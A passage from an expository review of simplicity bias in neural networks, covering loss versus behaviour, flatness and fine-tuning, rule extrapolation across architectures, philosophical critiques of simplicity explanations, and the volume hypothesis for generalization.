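3. The extra loss of $q$, known as the KL divergence, comes only from these prompts, so it is at most a constant times the probability that the source produces one.
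4. That probability shrinks exponentially with $n$, because a separator has to appear in exactly the right place after every example.

The result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\right) c^{\,n}$$

where $c<1$ depends on the source and $\delta$ is the small margin by which the wrong answer wins. With $c=0.5$ and 20 examples, the extra loss is less than a millionth of a nat, far too little for anyone to notice. Strictly, $q$ fails only at one prompt length, but the probabilities fall so fast that one could alter all longer prompts as well and keep the total tiny.

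The proof shows that low loss does not guarantee in-context learning. It doesn't show that training would produce a model like $q$, and simplicity bias gives a reason to doubt that it would, since the obvious way to describe $q$ is to describe $p$ and then list the exceptions.

### Equal loss before fine-tuning, different results after it

Two networks can compute exactly the same function, so that no test of their outputs can tell them apart, and still respond differently to further training. For example, the network $f(x)=abx$ computes $f(x)=x$ both when $a=b=1$ and when $a=10$, $b=0.1$. A small gradient step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The same fine-tuning example therefore changes the second network's function about fifty times as much.

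Liu and colleagues looked for such differences in trained models. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so they generated text from sources with known probabilities, such as a random grammar. Their transformers filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one. They measured how useful a model's internal representations were by training a linear classifier on them to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

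| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, trained to do badly on later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the least useful representations, even though its loss is the lowest possible. Training for longer after the loss had levelled off improved accuracy, and so did using a larger model with the same loss.

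Liu and colleagues explain these gains by flatness. Even at the lowest possible loss, the masked word remains uncertain, so each batch of text still pushes the parameters a little. They prove that with a very small learning rate, this noise makes SGD drift among the equally good settings towards those where the loss surface curves less. In a comparison on a third task, the ordinary transformer had a total curvature of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had 19.3 and 50.2%. (The theorem is about plain SGD, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a variant that rescales the step for each parameter.)

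Flatness is closely related to simplicity because a flat solution takes fewer bits to specify, as in singular learning theory. For a toy language of brackets, Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution counts opening and closing brackets, and that this solution also solves a related task. Other solutions fit the training task by combining many random features. On this account, a form of simplicity bias determines which model training finds among those with equal loss.

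### Tests on real language models

Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that reaching saturation on real, large-scale text was computationally infeasible, and some later evidence suggests that loss is a good guide to ability on such text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, with the same corpus, tokenization and architecture. Models with equal pre-training loss did equally well on downstream tasks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how losses on different datasets relate to each other. The pre-training data determined these relationships, while model size, optimizer settings and even the choice between a transformer and a quite different architecture generally made little difference.

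These findings count against large hidden differences between ordinary models, but they are compatible with the logical point that equal loss does not guarantee equal behaviour. If all ordinary training methods share a bias, models they train to the same loss will behave in much the same way, so loss will predict their abilities even though other models with that loss could have different ones.

Fine-tuning reveals clearer exceptions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report that after instruction tuning, a version of the open model OLMo-1B pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the parameters becoming more sensitive to any change as pre-training continues. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar reversal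 in OLMo-2-1B models. Two models with pre-training losses of 2.621 and 2.706, trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, did noticeably better after fine-tuning than one with a lower loss of 2.609.

Flatness can explain part of this. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the loss on the original data rises by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. A flatter model loses less for the same movement. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) confirms that a training method designed to find flat regions reduces the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes, and with it the damage. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models whose learning rate stayed high until the end of pre-training looked worse before fine-tuning and better after it. Across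 the different schedules, sharpness and performance after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71.

Flatness is less useful for predicting how well a model learns the new task. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on four commercial tasks with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. For a given model, task and tuning method, lower loss generally went with better task performance, and flatness did not reliably improve the prediction. However, flatter models tended to remain better at following general instructions. Across eight checkpoints from two optimizers, the correlation between sharpness and instruction-following ability was −0.71, compared with −0.36 for loss.

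Of the two optimizers, Muon, a recent and fast alternative to AdamW, found the flatter solutions. But in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) conclude from simplified networks that Muon lacks gradient descent's tendency to learn simple functions first, and that it may be prone to fitting spurious features. The settings differ, since O'Neill and colleagues used Muon only for fine-tuning, but the two results together are a reason not to treat flatness and simplicity as the same thing.

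### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior over models with equal test loss, much like the Oxford group's prior over functions, and list simplicity bias as a candidate explanation. Such an explanation should predict which of two rules a model keeps following when a prompt breaks the other.

Several of the same researchers tested rule extrapolation more widely in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024). They used six artificial languages, each defined by two rules, and five architectures. One of these, a linear model, could not learn the languages at all. The others were the transformer, the LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory), xLSTM (a recent extension of the LSTM), and Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer that also carries a running memory). The percentages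 show how often each architecture followed the unbroken rule.

| Language | Rule to keep | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| b's, then a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| a's, then b's | Equal counts | 15.4 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal counts | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
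| Two bracket types, nested | Square brackets paired and nested | 12.7 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| Two bracket types, free order | Square brackets paired | 12.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

"Chance" here means choosing every token at random. The transformer did best at counting and nesting, though its test loss in those two languages was almost the same as the LSTM's. It failed on even numbers, including for prompts that broke no rule.

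The exact figures deserve some caution. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training, because behaviour can change a lot when the loss barely changes. They also chose the most probable token at each step. When they instead sampled tokens according to the models' probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall.

To describe what an ideal learner should do with an impossible prompt, they adapted the Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs. Each program $p_i$ in their version specifies how to continue every prompt, including those that never occur in the training data $D$. The prediction is a weighted average:

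$$P(x \mid \text{prompt}, D) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(x \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad w_i \propto 2^{-K(p_i)}\, p_i(D)$$

In ordinary Solomonoff induction, enough data overrides the prior weights. Here, no amount of data changes the relative weights of programs that agree on all possible training strings. If one such program is 5 bits shorter than another, it has 32 times the weight.

This formalizes the idea that simplicity breaks ties, but it predicts very little about particular cases. For example, two programs for the language of a's and b's can both produce exactly the training strings. Once a b has appeared, one adds b's until there are at least as many b's as a's, and the other adds whichever symbol is scarcer until the counts match. Both continue "abaa" with "bb", but given "abbb", the first stops and the second adds "aa". The prior favours the shorter program, but which one is shorter depends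 on the programming language. Mészáros and colleagues argue only informally that their ideal learner would extrapolate rules, and they derive none of the percentages in the table.

The evidence from training is also indirect. Early in training, a transformer gave most of its probability to strings that obeyed the ordering rule, and only later to strings that obeyed both the ordering and counting rules. This would be expected if the ordering rule is simpler, but it does not show whether a model will keep the counting rule in the extrapolation test.

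The differences between architectures are a more serious problem. The prior does not depend on architecture, so it gives the same prediction for all of them. Checking whether a number is even takes a very short program, yet on the second language the LSTM kept this rule every time and the transformer in 6.7% of cases. An account based on simplicity would need a measure that reflects what is simple for a transformer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) develops a related ideal learner and proves limits on its errors across a whole dataset of sequences, but offers it as an upper bound on what real models can achieve.

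### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

When several solutions fit the data equally well, a preference for simplicity can also select the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with essentially the same language, written in 0s and 1s. Suppose a learner has to decide whether a string belongs to the language and sees only strings of up to four symbols. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" classifies all of them correctly. This rule may well be shorter than one that counts, but it rejects every longer string that belongs to the language.

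Yang and colleagues then compare two ways of carrying out a long calculation. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all intermediate steps into one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. The comparison assumes that each learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. If the rule based on the whole text is shorter than any rule that works from the subproblems alone, the whole-text rule must get at least one training subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears by itself. If it got them all right, it would itself be a rule that works from the subproblems alone, which contradicts the premise that all such rules are longer.

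They tested the two methods with six-layer transformers that computed the last digit of expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Length of the full calculation, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5–2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5–3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
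| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The two are indistinguishable within the training range. On longer calculations, the chain-of-thought model soon does no better than guessing, even though Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer of this kind could imitate the recursive method with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more parameters. The chain-of-thought model could take a shortcut by copying an earlier intermediate value that happens to equal the final answer in the training examples. But the theorem describes an ideal learner that always finds the shortest rule, and the longer calculations also require the model to process longer texts than it has ever seen, which alone could cause some of the errors.

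## The objection that "simplicity" does not by itself explain anything

Most of the accounts so far have the same form: many functions fit the training data, networks tend to pick a simple one, and simple functions do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues, three philosophers, accept that networks have some preference among the functions that fit. They argue that nobody has explained why this preference helps, and that the word "simplicity" makes it seem explained.

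### Small classes and simple functions

Classical learning theory has a theorem about simplicity, but it concerns the whole class of functions a learner chooses from. Suppose the class has 1,000 functions and there are 10,000 training examples. With 95% confidence, the training error and the true error differ by at most 2.3 percentage points for every function in the class. This holds for any source of examples, as long as the examples are drawn from it independently. If the source is too complicated for any of the 1,000 functions to fit well, the training error will be high and the researcher will notice.

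The theorem depends only on the number of functions, whatever they are like. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) illustrates this with deliberately complicated rules. It lists all classification programs in a fixed order and keeps only those with the serial number $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For $m = 7$ the serial number has about 696,000 digits, so most of these programs are very long. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 of them. A program with a true error of 2% gets all 1,000 examples right with probability $0.98^{1000}$, or about 1.7 in a billion. The chance that any of the 168 fits perfectly despite an error of 2% or more is therefore below one in three million. A perfect fit is strong evidence even for a complicated rule, provided that the rule comes from a small enough set.

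Any program on a short list has a short name, its place in the list. So if these programs count as simple because "program number $7^{7^7}$" takes only a few symbols, "simple" means only "on a short list that someone drew up in advance".

The theory also supports a milder preference for simplicity when the learner's class is large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, considers a class divided into 100 nested subclasses of growing capacity. The learner accepts a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a smaller subclass. Compared with the guarantee for a learner that selects only for fit, its guarantee is about twice as tight if the best function is in the 25th subclass, and only slightly looser if the best function is in the last. This strategy is therefore sensible even for someone with no opinion about whether the truth is simple.

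### What the newer accounts assume

Networks that interpolate make no such trade, since they fit every label, including the wrong ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues find that theorists usually explain the success of these networks in three steps:

1. Training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, although nobody designed it to.
2. The favoured functions are simple, for example because they are smooth, have small weights or have short descriptions.
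3. Simple functions generalize better.

There is good evidence that networks favour some functions over others, but calling those functions simple is a matter of interpretation. The explanation depends on the claim that they generalize better, and the critics know of no theorem for this comparable to the classical one. The classical theorem supports a preference for small classes of functions. It does not cover a preference for the smoothest function that fits the data, which the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin calls "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Relying on smoothness means assuming that the source of the data is smooth.

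The contrast is real but less sharp than it appears, because the classical theorem guarantees only a small gap between training error and true error. For the true error to be low, the class must also contain a good function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this too is an assumption about the world. When the assumption is wrong, a classical learner's high training error reveals it, whereas a network that can fit anything has zero training error either way.

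### The same function in two languages

A preference for simple functions also requires a language in which to measure simplicity, and the three-bit example shows how much depends on that language. Call the bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose someone else describes the same inputs by $a'$, $b$ and $c$, where $a'$ is the same as $a$ unless $b$ and $c$ are both 1, in which case it is the opposite. This loses no information, because applying the same rule to $a'$ recovers $a$. In each of the five labelled inputs, $b$ or $c$ is 0, so "$a$ is 1" and "$a'$ is 1" both fit the data perfectly.

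| Unseen input | "$a$ is 1" | "$a'$ is 1" |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | no | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

Two learners who each choose the simplest rule in their own terms will disagree about two of the three unseen inputs, and each will find the other's rule needlessly complicated. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about equations, which can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. The capacity of a class does not depend on what the inputs are called. If a class can label ten inputs in every possible way, it can still do so after someone renames them.

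Kolmogorov complexity is supposed to solve the problem, because any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other. If an interpreter for language $V$, written in language $U$, takes $c$ bits, then for every string $x$

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

If one fixes two languages and then considers longer and longer strings, the complexities per symbol converge, so a fixed constant hardly matters for very long strings. But as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, if one fixes the string first, one can find two languages in which its complexity differs by any amount. One can also make any chosen function short by taking an existing code, putting a 1 in front of every code word, and using 0 for the chosen function. That function then takes one bit, and every other function takes only one bit more than before.

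The constant is not small compared with the functions researchers study. The full output table of a seven-bit function, like those in the Oxford group's experiments, takes 128 bits, while even a very compact interpreter takes hundreds. For functions of that size, the inequality allows any ranking by simplicity.

Counting parameters doesn't help either. The rule "yes if $\sin(\alpha x) > 0$" has a single parameter, but the class of all such rules has unlimited capacity. For the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, $\alpha = 101\pi$ gives the answers yes, no, yes, and $\alpha = 1011\pi$ gives no, yes, no. Other values of $\alpha$ give the remaining six patterns, and the trick works for any number of inputs spaced in this way. (Each further input adds about one digit to $\alpha$, so counting bits would reveal what counting parameters hides. But then one needs a code again.)

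### Solomonoff induction and compressors

Several supporters of simplicity bias compare networks to Solomonoff induction, which eventually predicts well on any sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg doubts that its preference for short programs is what makes it reliable. If program $i$ has the starting weight $w_i$, the weighted average gives the data at least $w_i$ times the probability that program $i$ gives them, so its total loss exceeds that program's loss by at most

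$$-\log_2 w_i \text{ bits}$$

Giving a 1,000-bit program a weight of $2^{-1000}$ yields the familiar guarantee of about 1,000 bits. But the derivation works for any positive weights, so weights assigned by lottery would yield a guarantee of the same form. The method is reliable in the long run because it gives every program a positive weight.

Every computable approximation to Solomonoff induction lacks this reliability. Any computable predictor can be defeated by a sequence in which each digit is the one the predictor considers less likely. Saying that networks approximate Solomonoff induction also doesn't distinguish them from other methods because, as Sterkenburg notes, any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal language and limit on computation.

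Sterkenburg raises a similar doubt about Mingard and colleagues' use of a Lempel-Ziv compressor as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. He considers the match between the network's prior and this compressor interesting and possibly significant, but he sees little use in treating the compressor as an approximation to a universal standard. For any predictor, there is some compressor that gives short descriptions to the data the predictor favours. The experiments therefore identify one particular bias, and someone still has to explain which data it suits.

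Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, concede much of this, although Louis belongs to the Oxford group. They agree that theorems about algorithms that prefer short hypotheses give no reason to think short hypotheses are more likely to be true. They do not regard the dependence on language as a defect, because the choice of language affects what a computer can learn in a reasonable time. For example, some rules have three alternatives, such as "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$) or ($e$ and $f$)". Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. But every such rule is equivalent to a list of "or" conditions that must all hold, and finding a list that fits is easy. They conclude that the key question for AI is "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

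### Three attempts to close the gap

The most direct answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and treats this as a basic principle that nothing deeper can justify. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but then the assumption cannot also explain that success. The problem of language also remains, because even if the laws of physics are short, a definition of "cat" in the language of physics may be impractically long.

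Perhaps people make the data simple. They decide what to measure, sort it into categories and standardize the results, so a dataset may contain simple patterns even if the world has few. This explanation is easier to investigate than the simplicity of the world, because one could compare curated data with uncurated data. It helps least with text because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, language models train on whatever counts as language on the internet, and people hardly construct those data the way they construct an image dataset. One could reply that language is itself a human product that every child has to learn, but that claim is specific to language and needs its own evidence.

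The most modest answer is that a bias suits some domains and not others. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue this for photographs, whose pixels have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are good at exploiting. Teney and colleagues' finding that ReLU networks suit images better than tables also supports this answer. It has the best evidence of the answers, but it isn't a general explanation, because each domain needs its own account and the helpful bias need not be towards simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues are unsure whether Batterman and Woodward would call the bias they describe a simplicity bias.

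Goldblum and colleagues defend the general explanation. They argue that real datasets from very different domains share structure, so a single bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity can work for all of them. They used trained networks to compress the labels of tabular and image datasets, and the compressed labels were much smaller than the originals for the image datasets and most of the tabular ones. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

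But this test cannot show why networks succeed, because compressibility in this sense is a consequence of their success. The compressed size includes the network's own file, but the file adds less per label as the number of labels grows. With enough examples, the labels are therefore compressible whenever a network of fixed size predicts them better than guessing does. The success of image networks on tabular data is better evidence, because nobody designed those networks for tables. But public datasets are a selected sample, and Sterkenburg cites a textbook's suggestion that people tend to ignore problems on which a preference for simplicity fails.

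Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that a transformer does only a limited amount of computation per input, so it cannot run many short programs that would generalize well. Low Kolmogorov complexity therefore does not make a function easy for a transformer to compute.

### Whether compression bounds supply the missing theorem

The compression bound limits the error of a single trained network by the size of its file, so it looks like the theorem the critics want. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. An earlier paper by Lotfi and colleagues justifies that assumption by the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, but the critics want to know why the right kind of structure is there.

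They are right about tightness but understate the bound, which holds for any source of independent examples. A bad assumption leads to a large file, much as it leads to a high training error in the classical theory. A researcher who has compressed a network to a small file can therefore be confident that its true error is close to its training error, without assuming that the world is simple. The bound does not explain why training on real data produces networks that compress well.

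The researcher must fix the code in advance. Suppose a network has memorized 10,000 random yes/no labels, so its true error is 50%. If a code names this network 0, its file is one bit long, and the formula puts the true error below 1.4%. This bound is wrong because the theorem does not apply to a code devised after seeing the labels. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook in which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David write that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". In their view, what matters is that the choice of code does not depend on the training sample.

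### Choosing the measure before the result

Theorists can call any result simple if they choose the description language after seeing what a network has learned. They need to choose their measure of complexity beforehand so that the results could show their explanation to be wrong. Goldblum and colleagues did this when they tested GPT-3 on number sequences. They defined complexity by a short list of arithmetic operations, and the model's probabilities might not have fallen as complexity rose. The Lempel-Ziv measurements also meet this condition, regardless of how they relate to Kolmogorov complexity.

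By contrast, someone might say that the LSTM learned to keep numbers even and the transformer did not because the rule is simple for the LSTM and complex for the transformer. Without an independent measurement of simplicity, this only redescribes the result. Marty and colleagues had such a measurement, the speed at which networks learned each feature by itself.

For text, a substantive claim about simplicity might concern verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", the main noun of the subject, rather than "cabinet", the nearest noun. In many other sentences, the two rules give the same answer. A researcher could train a language model on text that excludes every sentence where the rules differ, then test it on such sentences. In a notation that refers to words by position, the nearest-noun rule is shorter. In a notation that already describes phrases,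 because the rest of the grammar needs them, the main-noun rule may be just as short or shorter. Someone who chose the notation after seeing the result could present either outcome as a success for simplicity.

To rule this out, the researcher would have to publish the notation and the length of both rules before training the model. If the preference has the form of the Solomonoff prior, the researcher could also predict the odds, since each bit by which a rule is shorter should double its odds of winning over repeated training runs. A single pair of rules would prove little, because a guess is right half the time. But with 20 unrelated pairs, all measured in the same notation, guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those based on how common similar patterns are in the training text, because a model could follow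 the more common pattern without any preference for short rules.

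## Whether the bias comes from the architecture or from gradient descent

Functions that generalize may fill most of the region of a network's parameter space that fits the training data, so almost any method of finding a fit would find a good one. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. Alternatively, such functions may be rare even among the fits, and gradient descent reaches them because of how it moves through the space. The volume hypothesis is a stronger claim than the Oxford group's finding about the prior over functions, since a network can be biased towards simple functions in general even if most of the functions that fit a particular dataset generalize poorly.

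*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a region twice as wide along each of $N$ parameters has $2^N$ times the volume. With a million parameters, being 1% wider in every direction multiplies the volume by more than $10^{4300}$. If good solutions tend to be even slightly flatter, they could therefore occupy far more volume than bad ones, unless the bad regions are numerous enough to make up for their smaller size.

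### Guessing the weights

Researchers can test the hypothesis by training networks without gradients. In "guess and check", a researcher draws random weights, keeps the network if it gets every training example right, and otherwise draws again. If good solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data, the networks that pass should generalize as well as those trained by gradient descent.

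In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) reported that networks found by guessing weights at random had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. They used LeNet, a small image network, here with over 10,000 parameters, to tell apart two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They redrew all the weights, each uniformly from −1 to 1, until the network fit the training set. The training sets had only 2 to 32 examples, because pure luck gets 32 yes/no labels right about once in four billion tries. Fitting the training set did not guarantee good test accuracy, since the same network could fit it and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

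Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights in each layer. Networks that get every training label right can still differ in loss, depending on how confident their answers are. In their presentation of the work, the group says that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses. This is a large concession, since the volume hypothesis is about typical solutions and the typical guessed network did worse than the ones SGD found.

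Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights were a second problem. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of zeros and sevens and 2,000 networks per method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD rose to 96.3%. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the training labels are right, and SGD practically stops. Weight size doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change any of its yes/no answers.

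Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing, which already fitted the training data perfectly. Almost all of them improved, and they ended up about as good as networks trained in the ordinary way. So better solutions existed, but they took up only a small part of the weight space that fits the training data.

A guessed network's 82.8% accuracy is far above the 50% expected from a coin toss, and gradient descent had no part in it. In this experiment, the architecture accounts for about 33 percentage points of accuracy and SGD for another 13 or 14. SGD looks more important if we measure the error rate, which it cut from 17.2% to 3.7%. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, and it was unclear whether the result would hold with more.

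### Measuring volumes that guessing cannot reach

Labelling 600 images in ten classes correctly by pure luck would take about $10^{600}$ guesses. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a technique from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most of the volume at low training loss had test results at least as good as those of carefully tuned SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, although in one example the advantage faded when the network was 1,000 units wide.

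A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), reports that such high-volume solutions can also be more robust. When networks that had learned modular arithmetic had to memorize noisy new data, those sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile these results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They suspected that the results differed because of the amount of training data, so they measured volumes for 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, which makes volume a count of weight settings. The smallest network had 75,958 weights and hence $2^{75{,}958}$ settings.

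They counted with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which can be pictured as a walk through the settings:

1. Flip a few weights at random (typically three to nine) and compute the training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$ of the new network.
2. Accept the move with probability $\min\left(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$, where $g$ is the current estimate of how many settings have a given pair of accuracies, and $A'$ and $Q'$ belong to the new network.
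3. Raise the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands, which makes returning there less likely.

At first the walk lands most often on common pairs of accuracies, which raises their estimates. A higher estimate makes the walk less likely to land on a pair, so eventually it visits all pairs about equally often. If one pair's estimate is then a million times another's, that pair contains about a million times as many settings. The longest calculation took 645 hours. Among settings with perfect training accuracy, the counts peaked so sharply at one test accuracy that a randomly chosen setting would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it. For the smallest network, the table compares this peak with the test accuracy from gradient descent on the full training set.

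| Dataset | Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent | Lead of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 points |

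The lead shrank with more data but did not vanish. It also generally shrank with more data for a wider network and a deeper one, but on MNIST it rose for the deeper one, from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

The accuracy gap may have shrunk partly because both methods were getting closer to 100%. On MNIST, the random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure gradient descent's lead grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

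The amount of data doesn't fully explain why Yang and colleagues got a different result either. Their MNIST test used only 250 training images, but Pakman and colleagues still found leads of 8 to 17 points with 300. However, the MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had just 362 parameters, far fewer per training image. Perhaps the ratio of data to network size explains the difference, but neither study varied it systematically. The studies also differ in their use of binary weights, and Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks are not models of modern large-scale training.

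Full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness from small batches, beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. So in these networks, at least, gradient descent's advantage over random solutions did not come from the noise in SGD.

### A case where the answer depends on the network's shape

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves results for a much simpler system, where the task is to recover a table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the table had 25 entries and the learner got 15 of these sums, which is too few unless the table has some structure. The table had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. The "network" is a product of matrices, $W = W_d \cdots W_2 W_1$, optionally with an activation function between them.

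When the matrices are very wide, guess and check does no better than ignoring the measurements. Each entry of a wide random product is a sum of many random terms, and in the limit the entries behave like independent random numbers, so guesses that match the measurements contain no information about anything unmeasured. When there are very many layers, guess and check succeeds because a long product of random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, which makes it close to rank one. In tests with linear and tanh networks, gradient descent from small starting weights did well at every width and depth tried.

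In wide, shallow products, the bias comes entirely from gradient descent, while in deep ones it already comes from the architecture. However, the proof about width covers linear and tanh activations but not ReLU, and the proof about depth requires a linear network and a rank-one table.

Results from image networks do not fit this division, and they conflict with one another. Peleg and Hein found that extra width improved networks trained with SGD but left guessed networks about the same, and that extra depth made guessed networks worse. In the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, random solutions were slightly better in the wider network in five of six comparisons, and depth had mixed effects. No one can yet predict from a network's width and depth how much of its bias comes from training.

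### Simple patterns come first

Networks trained with gradient descent also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues trained networks on data with partly wrong labels and found that accuracy on clean test data rose at first, then fell as the networks memorized the wrong labels. Kalimeris and colleagues reported in 2019 that early in training, a linear classifier could account for nearly all of a network's performance. The network then learned more complex distinctions while retaining what the linear classifier got right.

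When the function to be learned is a curve or an image, the same tendency appears as spectral bias: networks fit low frequencies before high ones, so a picture starts out blurred and becomes sharper. The reason is easiest to see in very wide networks, where training hardly changes any single weight. There the error splits into components that shrink independently,

$$e_k(t) = e_k(0)\, e^{-\mu_k t}$$

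where $t$ is training time and the rate $\mu_k$ is generally lower for higher frequencies. If one component shrinks 100 times as fast as another, the slow one still has 95% of its original error when the fast one is down to 1%.

The two explanations are hard to separate because gradient descent quickly learns whatever the architecture makes easy to change. The exponential decay of the error comes from gradient descent, but the architecture determines the rates, and a different activation function can make high frequencies easier to learn.

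The order in which a network learns affects the result only if the network never learns everything. This happens when training stops early, as with the wrong labels, or when a simple function already explains every label, because the loss is then nearly flat and little drives the network to add complications. But training does not necessarily remove complications that were there from the start. In a linear model, weights that start at zero end at the smallest exact fit, as Zhang and colleagues showed, whereas weights that start large keep any part of their initial values that the training data do not affect. This is probably another reason SGD did badly from the large starting weights Chiang and colleagues used.

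### Small weights and short programs

Many developers also push the weights towards zero throughout training, by weight decay. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects this practice with program length. The theorem concerns a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, with a growing text to work on, until it decides to halt. Each weight must be a multiple of some fixed step $\delta$ and stay below a fixed maximum. For a function $f$ that such a network can compute,

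$$\min_{\theta\,:\,f_\theta = f} \frac{\sum_i |\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, $p$ is any number from 1 upwards (2 for ordinary weight decay), and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. Despite the paper's title, then, the smallest norm corresponds to the complexity divided by its logarithm.

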